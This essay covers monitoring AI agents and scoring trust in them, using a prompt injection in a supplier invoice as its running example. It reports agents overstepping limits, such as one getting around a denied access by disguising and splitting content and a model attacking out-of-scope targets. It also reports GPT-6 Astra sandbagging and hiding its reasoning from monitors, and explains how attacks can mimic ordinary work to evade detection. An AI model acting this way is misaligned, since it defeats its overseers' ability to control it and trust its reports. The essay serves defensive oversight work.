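5. Preferring the simplest combination of reward and planner does not help, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any can be. One is an agent that wants nothing and just does what it does.
6. The combination that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to describe the agent's particular biases.
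7. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what the agent is likely to want, or about how rational it is, that do not come from the observations.

They call these "normative assumptions". An especially awkward case arises when both the goal and the quality of the planning are reversed. An agent that wants suppliers to be paid and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants them not to be paid and always picks the worst action for that goal. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

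Some of these steps are better supported than others. The third has a short proof. The fifth holds if simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language, though nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. The sixth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human biases and the fact that researchers have long failed to find a simple theory of those biases. The conjecture may be weaker for AI agents. But the example of the reversed agent does not depend on it, and that example is enough to show that behaviour and simplicity alone cannot identify a goal.

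### Separating a few explanations

A monitor often does not need to identify a unique goal. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with a machine that infers what a person wants and then tries to bring it about, where a wrong inference could be disastrous. A monitor only has to decide whether a planted instruction explains the run better than ordinary work does. To do this, it can make the mild normative assumption that the agent pursues any goal with its usual competence, which excludes an agent that always fails on purpose.

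The company can test part of this explanation by giving the agent 100 test invoices with planted instructions and counting how many runs follow R-L-E-P. If 80 do, the likelihood of 0.8 comes from measurement and no longer depends on a theory of rational planning. The proposed cause is also outside the agent, so an investigator can open the invoice and look for the hidden text.

This inference works less well when an attacker imitates ordinary work. If the planted text also tells the agent to match the purchase order, the run becomes R-L-E-M-P, which has a probability of 0.014 under ordinary work. With the same prior and a likelihood of 0.8, the posterior is 5% instead of 29%. In the example of the invoice for goods that never arrived, the actions provide almost no evidence.

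The calculation can also mislead if the true explanation is not on the list, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed explanations. Suppose that in one run out of 500, a clerk tells the agent to register a confirmed change and pay at once because the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. Suppose also that 90% of these runs follow R-L-E-P. If the company adds this explanation to the list, the explanation's posterior is 40%, and the posterior for a planted instruction falls from 29% to 18%. A monitor that left it out would overestimate the chance of fraud. An "other" category with a small prior would be a useful reminder that the list may be incomplete, but nobody can say how likely the actions are under an explanation they have not thought of.

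Sometimes predicting the agent's next action is enough, without naming a goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write short programs that might describe an agent's behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that would have predicted its past actions. The company could use a program such as "if an invoice contains a new account number, register it and pay" to anticipate the next diverted payment. The program would not show whether the operator set the agent up this way or an attacker was exploiting it.

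The reply is weakest when the question is about the agent's own goal, because the list of possible goals is open-ended and the company cannot plant a goal in a test as easily as it can plant text in an invoice. If an agent that wants to serve the company and an agent that wants to avoid being replaced would both process every ordinary invoice correctly, the likelihoods are equal, and the odds stay the same however many runs the company observes. The odds can change only in a situation where the two agents would act differently.

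## Comparing actions with the assigned task

Many monitors check whether an agent's actions serve the assigned task and stay within its limits, without trying to infer the agent's ultimate goals. In the run with the changed bank account, R-L-E-P, the agent edits the supplier's bank details and pays without matching the invoice to the purchase order. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the clerk asked for and on the company's standing rules.

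| Request on record | Comparison with R-L-E-P |
|---|---|
| "Process today's invoices" | The edit exceeds the request, and the missing match breaks a standing rule |
| "Process today's invoices and register the bank changes on the confirmed list" | The edit fits if the list contains this supplier and the account ending in 8843, but the missing match still breaks the rule |
| "Register the new account for supplier 212, but don't pay until Friday" | The edit fits, but the payment exceeds the request |
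| "Do whatever supplier 212 needs" | Almost nothing exceeds the request |

The comparison needs no history of the agent, so it works on an agent's first day and for an agent that the company starts for a single job. A rare bank edit passes if someone requested it. An agent that has copied every invoice to an outside address since its first day fails, because nobody asked for the copies. The monitor also doesn't have to weigh explanations with Bayes' rule, because an edit that nobody requested is outside the task whether hidden text, a misreading or a shortcut led to it.

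The monitor needs a record of the request and of who had the authority to make or change it. A monitor that treats a prompt injection as a request will approve the edit. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* treats a user's change to the task as a new task and clears its memory, which avoids false alarms when a clerk adds work halfway through. But an attacker could also clear the memory if hidden text in an invoice passed for such a change. The harness therefore has to mark which words came from the clerk, and the company has to record whether that clerk may approve bank changes.

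Agents are more likely to stay within a task's limits when the instructions state them explicitly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports on simulated cybersecurity tests of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on third parties outside the scope of its task, although its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the scope. It went beyond the scope much less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits. Such an instruction also gives a monitor a definite rule to check actions against.

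### Role, goal and evidence

*Beyond Suspicious Steps*, published in August 2026, defines "ontological trust" as a relation between a task and the trace so far. The relation holds as long as that partial trace still corresponds to the task the user authorised. "Ontological" refers to the identity of the task, since an agent can drift into a different task through steps that each look reasonable. Unlike a trust level, which covers many runs, ontological trust applies to a single run.

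The paper divides the authorisation into the role (what the agent may do), the goal (what result it should pursue) and the evidence (what information it may rely on). If the clerk wrote only "Process today's invoices", the bank edit is doubtful on all three because it goes beyond the agent's role in that task, changes where the money goes, and relies on an account number that appears only in the invoice.

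The paper's monitor, called RGE after these three parts, uses a language model to describe the task and the steps. Before the run, the model lists a few requirements for completing the task and the observations that would confirm each one. For an invoice, one requirement might be a successful purchase-order match. After each action, the model fills in a form with fixed categories. For example, it labels the action's fit with the role as fully consistent, mildly unusual, weakly consistent or inconsistent. The model is instructed not to judge whether the action is harmful.

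Fixed rules do the rest. They convert the labels into numbers (the four above become 1.00, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10) and combine these into deviations *r*, *g* and *e* for role, goal and evidence, each between 0 and 1. The deviation of one step is:

*u* = 0.34*r* + 0.33*g* + 0.33*e* + 0.25*φ*

The term *φ* is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.40. If they do, *φ* is the geometric mean of the amounts by which they exceed it, each divided by 0.60. After each step, the monitor multiplies its running sum by 0.85 and adds *u*. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches 0.65, and some patterns of labels can also trigger one. The monitor also has a threshold of 0.75 for *u* at a single step, but this can never raise the first alarm, because the sum is always at least as large as *u* and has a lower threshold.

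Suppose R and L have no deviation, and the labels for E give *r* = 0.8, *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.6. The weighted deviations add up to 0.635, just below the threshold. All three values exceed 0.40, so *φ* is 0.33 and adds 0.083, bringing the sum to 0.718. The monitor therefore raises an alarm after the edit, in time to stop the payment if the harness waits for the result.

The running sum is meant to detect small deviations that persist. The table compares two test runs in which the agent kept acting after it had finished its task. In one, it had set a computer's volume to the maximum. In the other, it had answered a question about a company's accounts, then cross-checked the answer.

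| Extra step | Volume: deviation | Volume: running sum | Accounts: deviation | Accounts: running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.20 | – | – |

The monitor raised an alarm at the second extra step of the volume task, but the accounts task ended just below the threshold.

Because the rules are fixed, an auditor can replay the calculation and find the label that caused an alarm. The labels are still a model's judgements, and any mistakes in them add up. If the model assigns a deviation of 0.1 to every step of a harmless run, the sum reaches the threshold at step 23. The longest test run had 18 steps, so the results do not show how often the monitor would interrupt longer harmless runs.

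### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers built 248 traces from 80 tasks in OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), FinanceBench (questions about companies' annual filings) and EICU-AC (queries to a database of patient records). Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in every trace. It stayed on the task in 80 traces. In 81 "drift" traces, it began in the same way and then departed from the task at a known step. In the other 87, it seemed to make progress but left a requirement unmet, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing, which the paper calls pseudo-consistency.

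The table gives the results with two different models filling in the form.

| | OSWorld | FinanceBench | EICU-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift caught, GPT-4o | 22 of 24 | 26 of 27 | 30 of 30 |
| Drift caught, Qwen3.5-9B | 23 of 24 | 25 of 27 | 30 of 30 |
| Pseudo-consistency caught, GPT-4o | 30 of 31 | 1 of 26 | 1 of 30 |
| Pseudo-consistency caught, Qwen3.5-9B | 19 of 31 | 5 of 26 | 3 of 30 |
| False alarms, GPT-4o | 0 of 24 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 30 |
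| False alarms, Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 24 | 1 of 26 | 0 of 30 |

Pseudo-consistency was much easier to detect in desktop tasks, because the screen usually shows when the task is complete. Reading a filing or a patient record changes nothing that a monitor could observe, so needless checking looks like diligence. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* concludes that changing the threshold cannot solve this, and that the environment has to provide more evidence that a task is complete. In accounts payable, for example, the purchase-order system could record each successful match, though not how carefully the agent read the invoice, which no system records.

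The researchers attribute most remaining errors to the labels rather than the rules. The model tended to accept extra audit steps after the answer was complete, and it misjudged some cases where a financial analyst might reasonably have reframed the question. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, raised no false alarms but missed more of the drift in the clinical tasks.

Qwen raised two false alarms in 80 harmless runs, a rate of 2.5%. If one run in 1,000 departed from its task, and Qwen caught 96% of these as it did with the drift traces, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. GPT-4o raised no false alarms, but with 80 harmless runs its underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence).

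Some alarms would also come too late to stop a payment. With Qwen, the alarm came after the first deviating step in 15 of the 24 OSWorld drift traces, typically one step later. In R-L-E-P, the payment comes immediately after the edit.

To check that the monitor responds to the task, the researchers kept harmless traces unchanged but replaced their task descriptions with those of other harmless tasks. The chance that a trace with a swapped description scored higher than one with its original description was between 96% and 99.9%, depending on the benchmark. This is good evidence that the score reflects how well the actions fit the task, not just how odd they look.

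The evidence for the fixed rules is weaker. RGE's average F1 score on drift was 86%, compared with 66% for the best of the four earlier monitors, which also flagged nearly every harmless run. But those monitors judge general safety or enforce set rules, and none compares a run with its task. In a separate experiment on 216 traces, language models scored finished runs for role, goal and evidence without the update rules. They ranked a deviating run above a harmless one at least 97% of the time. Much of RGE's improvement may therefore come from comparing the run with its task rather than from the fixed rules.

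### Ambiguous requests

A monitor can compare actions with a request only as precisely as the request is worded. In the earlier example of "update supplier 212", entering a new postal address and entering a new bank account both fit the wording, so a monitor could not detect wrong-goal execution if the agent changed the wrong one.

Before the agent acts, the system in *GIST-CMTF* (June 2026) lists possible goals and gives each a confidence value. If the highest value is too low or too close to the second highest, the agent can only ask the user a question. Suppose the values are 0.50 for the postal address, 0.42 for the bank account and 0.08 for the contact person, and the system requires a lead of 0.20. The postal address leads by only 0.08, so the agent has to ask. A stricter variant requires more confidence before the agent may write, send, delete or share anything.

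The researchers tested the system with seven models on 120 tasks, 40 of which had ambiguous requests such as "take care of this email". A version that always chose the most likely goal was wrong in 46.8% of ambiguous runs, compared with 2.1% when the system could ask first. However, the system that could ask also asked a needless question in 16.8% of runs with a clear request, which would be about five needless questions for a clerk who makes 30 clear requests a day.

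The first figure probably overstates the danger for ordinary agents, because the version that always chose a goal also limited the agent to the one tool that led towards it. When agents could see all 32 tools and the system did not choose a goal for them, they asked for clarification in about half of the ambiguous runs and never completed a wrong goal, but they succeeded in only 71% of runs. The tasks were also synthetic, with simulated tools and a prepared set of possible goals.

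When an agent asks the user a clarifying question, the answer gives a monitor a more specific request to compare later actions against. If the trace contains the answer "the postal address, please", a later change to the bank account clearly exceeds the request.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

OpenAI compares actions with requests on a much larger scale. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that looks for behaviour inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. It reads the whole conversation, including the instructions, the tool calls, their results and the agent's written reasoning. It assigns a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and people review the suspicious cases. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic,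 and most of the rest comes from unusual or local setups.

In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

The typical problem was an agent that tried too hard to finish its task. In one case, an agent was refused access and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split it into smaller pieces so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted method. An agent that behaves this way is working on the assigned task but exceeding its limits, so a monitor that checked only for progress towards the goal would miss the problem. OpenAI found that its own instructions had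 encouraged the behaviour. Rewording them reduced similar cases but did not eliminate them.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the 1,000 moderate alerts amount to one per 20,000 traces. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged about 200,000 traces. Reviewers can handle 1,000 alerts in five months, but IT Brief UK does not report how many were justified, and Snowflake's review found that most flagged sessions were authorised work.

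The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's recall. If the monitor recognised only one in ten runs of that severity, there would still be a 5% chance of no alert after 28 such runs. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended work. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test with agents that sabotage code, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

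Critics objected that OpenAI was using a model to judge related models, and that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. The OpenAI researcher who announced the system agreed that the company should watch for collusion and measure it. He thought the most capable models were the best monitors for now, and said that several monitors, including older models, read every trace. An older model is less likely to miss the same problems as the newest model, but it may miss more overall. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading commercial models correlate strongly, so monitors may share mistakes even if no model colludes.

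Another objection concerned OpenAI's statement that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported. Employees report what they happen to notice, so matching their reports is an easy test and gives little evidence about behaviour designed to escape detection. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to devise such an attack. He expected the monitor to detect the planning, because the models' reasoning was readable and they seemed unable to control it. This reply depends on agents continuing to write down their plans. He also called testing the monitor against deliberately hidden reasoning a high priority.

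### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text that a model produces while working towards an answer or action. It can distinguish between different explanations for the same actions. Before editing the bank details, the accounts-payable agent might write "The clerk's list confirms the new account" or "The invoice tells me to change the account and skip the match". The tool calls could be R-L-E-P in both cases.

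OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final outputs than when they read the reasoning. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Even monitors that saw only the reasoning clearly outperformed those that saw only tool calls and final answers. Monitors that saw everything did best, and detection tended to improve as the agents wrote longer reasoning.

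The paper's score is recall multiplied by the share of harmless runs the monitor doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. The score doesn't depend on the base rate. A monitor with 60% recall and no false alarms scores 0.6, as does one with perfect recall and a 40% false-positive rate. With 10 harmful runs in 10,000, the first would raise six alerts and the second about 4,000. The comparison therefore supports recording the reasoning, but doesn't predict how many alerts a company would have to investigate.

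Investigators also use agents' reasoning after an incident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning.

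*Beyond Suspicious Steps* takes the opposite approach and states that its monitor has no access to the agent's hidden reasoning, so that it can work with any agent. However, the published instructions for its language model include a field for the agent's thoughts, so it is unclear whether the results rest on actions alone. The same instructions tell the model not to accept the agent's stated goal as proof that a step is legitimate. This rule is sensible for any monitor that reads reasoning, because an agent misled by an invoice may sincerely describe the edit as part of its job.

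### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

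Financial Express reports that researchers are losing control over what they can read of models' reasoning. When OpenAI instructed models to alter their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. These figures are for passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Astra sometimes wrote much less after researchers told it they were monitoring its reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

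Letting a monitor read the actions as well recovers only part of the loss in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitors with the full context also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths.

OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it has found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved about half as often, or that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful runs by one model and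 only 40 of 100 by the next, flags fall by half with no change in behaviour. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the final state of the files and systems the agents worked on.

Monitoring models through their written reasoning may continue to get harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write. Better basic training and some changes in model design made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more capable models to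 be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts.

When agents' reasoning reveals less, the main effect for a company monitoring them is that finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning becomes less reassuring. In the earlier calculation, the actions R-L-E-P alone gave a 29% probability of a planted instruction. Suppose the reasoning mentions a suspicious instruction in 0.5% of ordinary runs with this sequence. The table shows how the probability changes if the share of attacked runs whose reasoning mentions the instruction falls from 60% to 20%.

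| Attacked runs whose reasoning mentions it | Probability of a planted instruction if it is mentioned | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% |

A mention remains strong evidence in both cases. But with the less revealing model, reasoning that looks clean lowers the probability only from 29% to 25%, so the company still has to check the payment by other means.

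## Turning behavioural evidence into a trust level

Suppose the company confirms that hidden text in an invoice caused the run R-L-E-P, in which the accounts-payable agent changed a supplier's bank details and paid without a purchase-order match. It must then decide what the agent may do with the next invoice. In continuous trust evaluation, the relying party updates the agent's trust level after each observation and consults it before each decision. If the company instead tested the agent once and reviewed it a year later, the trust level would not reflect anything the agent did in between.

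### NIST's trust algorithm

Continuous evaluation is a principle of zero trust, an approach to network security in which requests are not trusted merely because they come from inside the company's network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), a 2020 guideline from the US standards agency NIST, describes a "trust algorithm" that grants or denies each request for access to a resource. The algorithm can draw on five kinds of input.

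| Input | For the accounts-payable agent's bank edit |
|---|---|
| Access request | The supplier record to be edited, and the software making the request |
| Subject database | The agent's identity and rights, and in some designs its past behaviour |
| Asset database | The state of the machine that runs the harness |
| Resource requirements | A rule that new accounts must be on the confirmed list |
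| Threat intelligence | Reports of hidden text in invoices at other companies |

An algorithm can treat these inputs as criteria or combine them into a score. With criteria, the agent may edit the bank details only if it meets every condition, so it can't make the edit if the account is missing from the confirmed list, however good its record is. With a score, the company gives each input a weight and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. A long clean record could then make up for the missing confirmation.

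The algorithm can also evaluate each request alone or together with earlier ones. Evaluating each request alone is faster, but it can miss an attack that stays within the account's permitted role, as both the edit and the payment in R-L-E-P did. In one of NIST's examples, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and an algorithm that uses this history raises an alert when the number passes 100. NIST prefers algorithms that use history, where the company's systems can support them.

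NIST suggests that unusual behaviour could trigger another authentication check. This works against a thief with a stolen password, but an agent misled by an invoice would still pass. A company therefore needs to check the action itself, for example by calling the supplier to confirm the invoice.

The guideline contains no formula for the weights and expects companies to tune them for each resource. *Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that propose ways to calculate trust in such networks. Half used a weighted sum, which is easy to interpret and fast enough to recalculate for every request. On a scale from 0 to 2, the studies averaged 1.1 for repeatedly re-evaluating trust during operation and 0.6 for improving the model as data accumulate. Researchers therefore seem to have worked more on calculating a trust level than on maintaining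 one, although a single reviewer gave all the scores.

### Counting good and bad runs

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, offer a simple way to calculate a trust level from a record. For *r* good runs and *s* bad ones, it is:

trust level = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula comes from applying Bayes' rule to the agent's record, assuming at the start that every chance of a good run, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. The result is a beta distribution, whose mean is the trust level. An agent with no record gets 0.5.

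After 200 clean runs, the level is 201/202, or 0.995. One harmful run lowers it only to 201/203, or 0.990, but doubles the estimated chance that the next run will be harmful, from 0.5% to 1%. The chance of harm is therefore the more informative number to display for an agent that is supposed to be reliable.

The company should store both counts, because the level alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. An agent with one good run out of two and an agent with 100 good runs out of 200 both have a level of 0.5, but the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.22 for the first agent and 0.035 for the second.

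### Weighting a harmful run

A company may want one fraud to lower the trust level more. If the harmful run counts as 50 bad runs, the level falls to 201/252, or 0.80. The company could justify this weight because a diverted payment does far more damage than a correct payment does good, and because the cause may persist, since other invoices in the queue may contain the same hidden text.

The weighted level is no longer a probability, however. A level of 0.80 does not mean that one payment in five is expected to be fraudulent. If the company multiplied that one-in-five figure by the size of a possible loss, it would count the severity of harm twice. It can use the weighted level to decide which agents to review first, but it needs the unweighted counts to calculate expected losses.

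Counting every alert as a harmful run would also overstate the chance of harm. In the base-rate example, 10,000 runs produced 109 alerts, of which 9 were true. A company that counted this way would put the chance of harm at 1.1%, when the true rate was 0.1%. An agent that often registers legitimate bank changes would lose trust because its normal work triggers alerts.

The company can instead split an uncertain run between the two counts according to the probability of harm. The table shows the result for R-L-E-P after 200 clean runs, with the probabilities from the earlier inference and a weight of 50.

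| What the investigator knows | Probability of harm | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Only the actions | 29% | 0.93 |
| The new account number appears only in the invoice | 89% | 0.82 |
| The invoice contains a hidden instruction, which the agent followed | 100% | 0.80 |

If the supplier instead confirms the new account, the company can reclassify the run as harmless, and the level returns to 0.995. The company can do this only if it has kept the evidence for each entry.

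### Forgetting old runs

The beta model assumes that the probability of success stays the same over time (ElSalamouny et al., 2009), but an agent's reliability can change with its model, its instructions or the invoices it receives. Jøsang and Ismail therefore included a forgetting factor, which gives old runs less weight than recent ones.

The company multiplies both counts by 0.99 before it adds each new run, so a run loses half its weight after 69 more runs. The good count cannot exceed 100, so the trust level cannot exceed 101/102, or 0.990. After 200 clean runs, the good count is 86.6 and the level is 0.989.

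The next table shows how the level recovers from a harmful run that counts as 50 and follows 200 clean ones.

| Clean runs since the harmful one | Level without forgetting | Level with a factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Forgetting makes the fall steeper, because fewer old successes offset the harmful run, but speeds up the recovery. At 60 invoices a day, the agent returns to 0.93 in less than four working days. An agent that runs once a month would need almost 17 years. A company can avoid this difference by applying the factor per day instead of per run, though an agent that is idle for a few months will then lose most of its record. The company can also forget good runs faster than harmful ones.

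Gradual forgetting is too slow for a sudden change. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the old model's 200 clean runs are weak evidence about the new one. The company might keep a tenth of the good count, which gives a level of 21/22, or 0.955. Whatever fraction it keeps is a guess until it has tested the new version on a set of invoices.

### What a clean record can rule out

The beta formula gives an average that depends on its starting assumption. Another calculation finds the highest chance of harm still compatible with the record. If each run has a probability *p* of being harmful, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 runs, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. So 200 clean runs rule out a harm rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out a rate of 1%. At 60 invoices a day, five days a week, that rate would mean an average of three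 harmful runs a week.

As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

| Chance of harm to rule out | Clean runs needed | Working days at 60 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 |

These numbers hold only if the company would have noticed any harm, and if the runs are independent and resemble future ones. If the company's checks find only 70% of harmful runs, 3,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a harm rate of up to 1.4 in 1,000. An agent's past behaviour may not predict its future behaviour, and even a stable agent's record may contain little evidence about the danger that matters.

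If one invoice in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, 3,000 runs will include only about three. Even if the agent ignored all three, it could still follow up to 63% of planted instructions (at 95% confidence). The company would learn more in an afternoon by giving the agent 300 test invoices with hidden instructions. If the agent ignored them all, the company could rule out, at the same confidence level, that it follows more than 1% of attacks of the kind tested.

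### One score or several

A trust level for invoice payments uses one kind of evidence. Two proposals for agents that deal with other organisations combine several kinds, and both include a published overall score.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a trust score for agents that use the Agent Transfer Protocol. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and its third revision, dated 30 October 2026, describes several parts as placeholders. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to reflect an agent's behaviour. It is separate from the agent's trust tier, which reflects how well the agent's identity has been verified, so a well-identified agent can have a poor score.

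The other proposal is the Trust Index of the Agent Name Service (ANS), a system from the domain registrar GoDaddy and others that ties each agent to an internet domain. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of trust data: verified identity, evidence of sound operation such as security audits, and behavioural reputation. Independent providers combine these layers into a Trust Index. The Linux Foundation announced in June 2026 that it intended to launch ANS.

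| | Hood's trust score | ANS Trust Index |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 |
| Dimensions | Provenance, attestation, behavioural history, peer reputation, compliance | Integrity, identity, solvency, behaviour, safety |
| Left to the issuer | The formula and the weights | The formula and the weights |
| Left to the relying party | Which issuers to accept, and what each score permits | Which providers to accept, and what to do with the result |

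A single score has practical advantages. A payment system that has to decide within moments whether to proceed can compare one number with a threshold. One number is also easier to track over time and to explain to the person who has to approve an exception.

The main disadvantage is that strength in one dimension can hide weakness in another. In Hood's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance, with no value for peer reputation. Its overall score is 0.78. Suppose its behavioural history falls to 0.10 after several diverted payments. The plain average of the four dimensions is then 0.675, still well above 0.50, the neutral score for an agent about which nothing is known. Even the geometric mean, which penalises low values more heavily, is 0.50.

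Hood recognises the problem and recommends that a low value on certain dimensions dominate the result. But his examples are provenance and attestation, and neither would change in the run with the changed bank account. For an agent that pays invoices, behavioural history should be able to lower the score at least as much as they can.

The behavioural inputs may miss the fraud. Hood's measures of behavioural history include violations of scope and budget, rejected requests for confirmation, correct referrals to a person, and time in service. The bank edit was within the agent's permissions and the agent did not ask for confirmation, so R-L-E-P might not affect any of these measures. Courtney, in *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*, lists transaction success rates, response times and community reports of malware as inputs to the ANS reputation layer. A payment to a criminal's account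 is a successful transaction with a normal response time, so only a later complaint from the supplier would reveal the fraud.

Scores can also be out of date. Hood recommends that a relying party accept a score for a payment only if it is no more than 30 seconds old, compared with 24 hours for simple queries. Yet he allows issuers to wait up to five minutes between updates to the score of an agent that makes payments. An issuer that waited the full five minutes would have a score recent enough for payments only a tenth of the time. In R-L-E-P, the payment came three seconds after the edit, so even a score within the 30-second limit would probably predate the suspicious action.

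Since both proposals leave the formula to the issuer, two issuers can give the same agent different scores. MolTrust's *June 2026. Big names. Big announcement. All that AI* (2026) objects that a relying party can check who signed a Trust Index but not how the provider calculated it. Credit bureaus also keep their formulas private, but people can dispute their credit scores. MolTrust doubts that disputes would work for agents that trade in milliseconds. MolTrust, which sells a competing service, publishes the formula and data for its own solvency score so that anyone can recalculate it.

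Publishing the formula would make errors easier to find, but a reproducible score can still measure the wrong thing. MolTrust's solvency score, for example, is based on deposits, which are no evidence of whether an agent follows hidden instructions. Hood recommends that issuers describe their methods publicly and show the individual dimensions of the score. A company can then ignore the overall score and set its own minimum for behaviour.

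### New agents and new identities

Hood recommends a score between 0.40 and 0.60 for a new agent, a range that includes the 0.5 given by the beta formula. The 0.5 reflects a lack of evidence about the agent. A company that read it as an even chance of harm in every run would never let the agent start, so the agent could never earn a record.

One solution is for the agent to prepare payments that staff check and release. Another is to use evidence from its peer group. Suppose other copies with the same model and harness have completed 3,000 runs, of which one was harmful. The company must again judge how much of that record to count for a new copy, and it might choose a tenth, which gives a level of 0.996.

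A system that trusts newcomers easily gives agents with bad records a reason to start again under new identities. In the earlier example, an agent's level fell to 0.80 after 200 clean runs and a fraud that counted as 50 bad runs. If old evidence keeps its full weight, the agent needs 768 more clean runs to reach 0.95, but only 18 under a new identity. Requiring a minimum number of runs before trusting any level narrows this gap, but a new identity is still quicker unless the minimum is very high.

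Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people interact repeatedly and can change their names for free. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built up a record, and no other arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats with new names. The alternatives are to charge for new identities or to issue each participant only one.

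Inside a company, an agent cannot normally rename itself, though a team may erase a bad record by redeploying the agent under another name. Between companies, the owner controls the name. ANS lets a Trust Index attach reputation to the agent's domain, so the record carries over to new software versions. Since a new domain is cheap, Courtney and colleagues also provide an optional field for a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for an organisation. A provider could combine the records of all agents registered with the same code. An owner could still leave the field blank or set up a new company, but a relying party can treat a blank field as a reason for caution.

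Keeping a record across versions prevents owners from escaping blame by releasing an update, but it also extends trust to new software that has no track record. A sensible compromise is for the relying party to give earlier good runs less weight after an update, but to count harmful ones in full until the owner shows that it has fixed the cause.

### Many small payments before a large one

An agent has correctly paid 1,000 invoices of about €40 each and is now about to pay €400,000. Its record contains no evidence about large payments, which may follow different rules and attract more determined criminals. The beta formula still gives a trust level of 0.999 and an expected loss of about €400, even though the earlier payments total about €40,000, a tenth of the new one.

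In an online market, a dishonest seller can exploit such a score by making many cheap, honest sales before one expensive fraud. An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice doesn't have to build up a record, because the company's own agent already has one. The attacker benefits if a high trust level has led the company to stop checking.

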